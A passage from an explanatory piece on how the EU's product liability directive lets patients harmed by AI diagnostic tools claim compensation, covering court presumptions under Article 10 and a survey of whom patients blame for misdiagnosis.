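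Article 10 also covers cases where technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the patient to prove the defect or the causal link, even after disclosure. If she shows that the defect, the link or both are likely, the court must presume what she can't prove, and the manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption. The directive's preamble gives the example of a causal link that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system.

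The patient therefore doesn't need an explanation of the model for her claim, although one could help either side. A manufacturer that can't account for its own model may find the presumption hard to rebut, which gives it a financial reason to keep good records and test its product. The patient still needs evidence that a defect is likely, because a bad outcome alone doesn't show this. Validation and monitoring data showing that the tool often missed patients like her would help.

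Under the directive, people can claim compensation for injury and certain other kinds of damage, but not for purely financial loss, such as that from a wrongly priced insurance policy. Claims that a doctor or hospital was negligent depend mostly on national law. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. The new rules mainly make it easier to sue the developer, but in the prostate cancer survey, more patients wanted to hold the hospital (76%) or the radiologist (70%) accountable for a misdiagnosis than the program's developer (55%).
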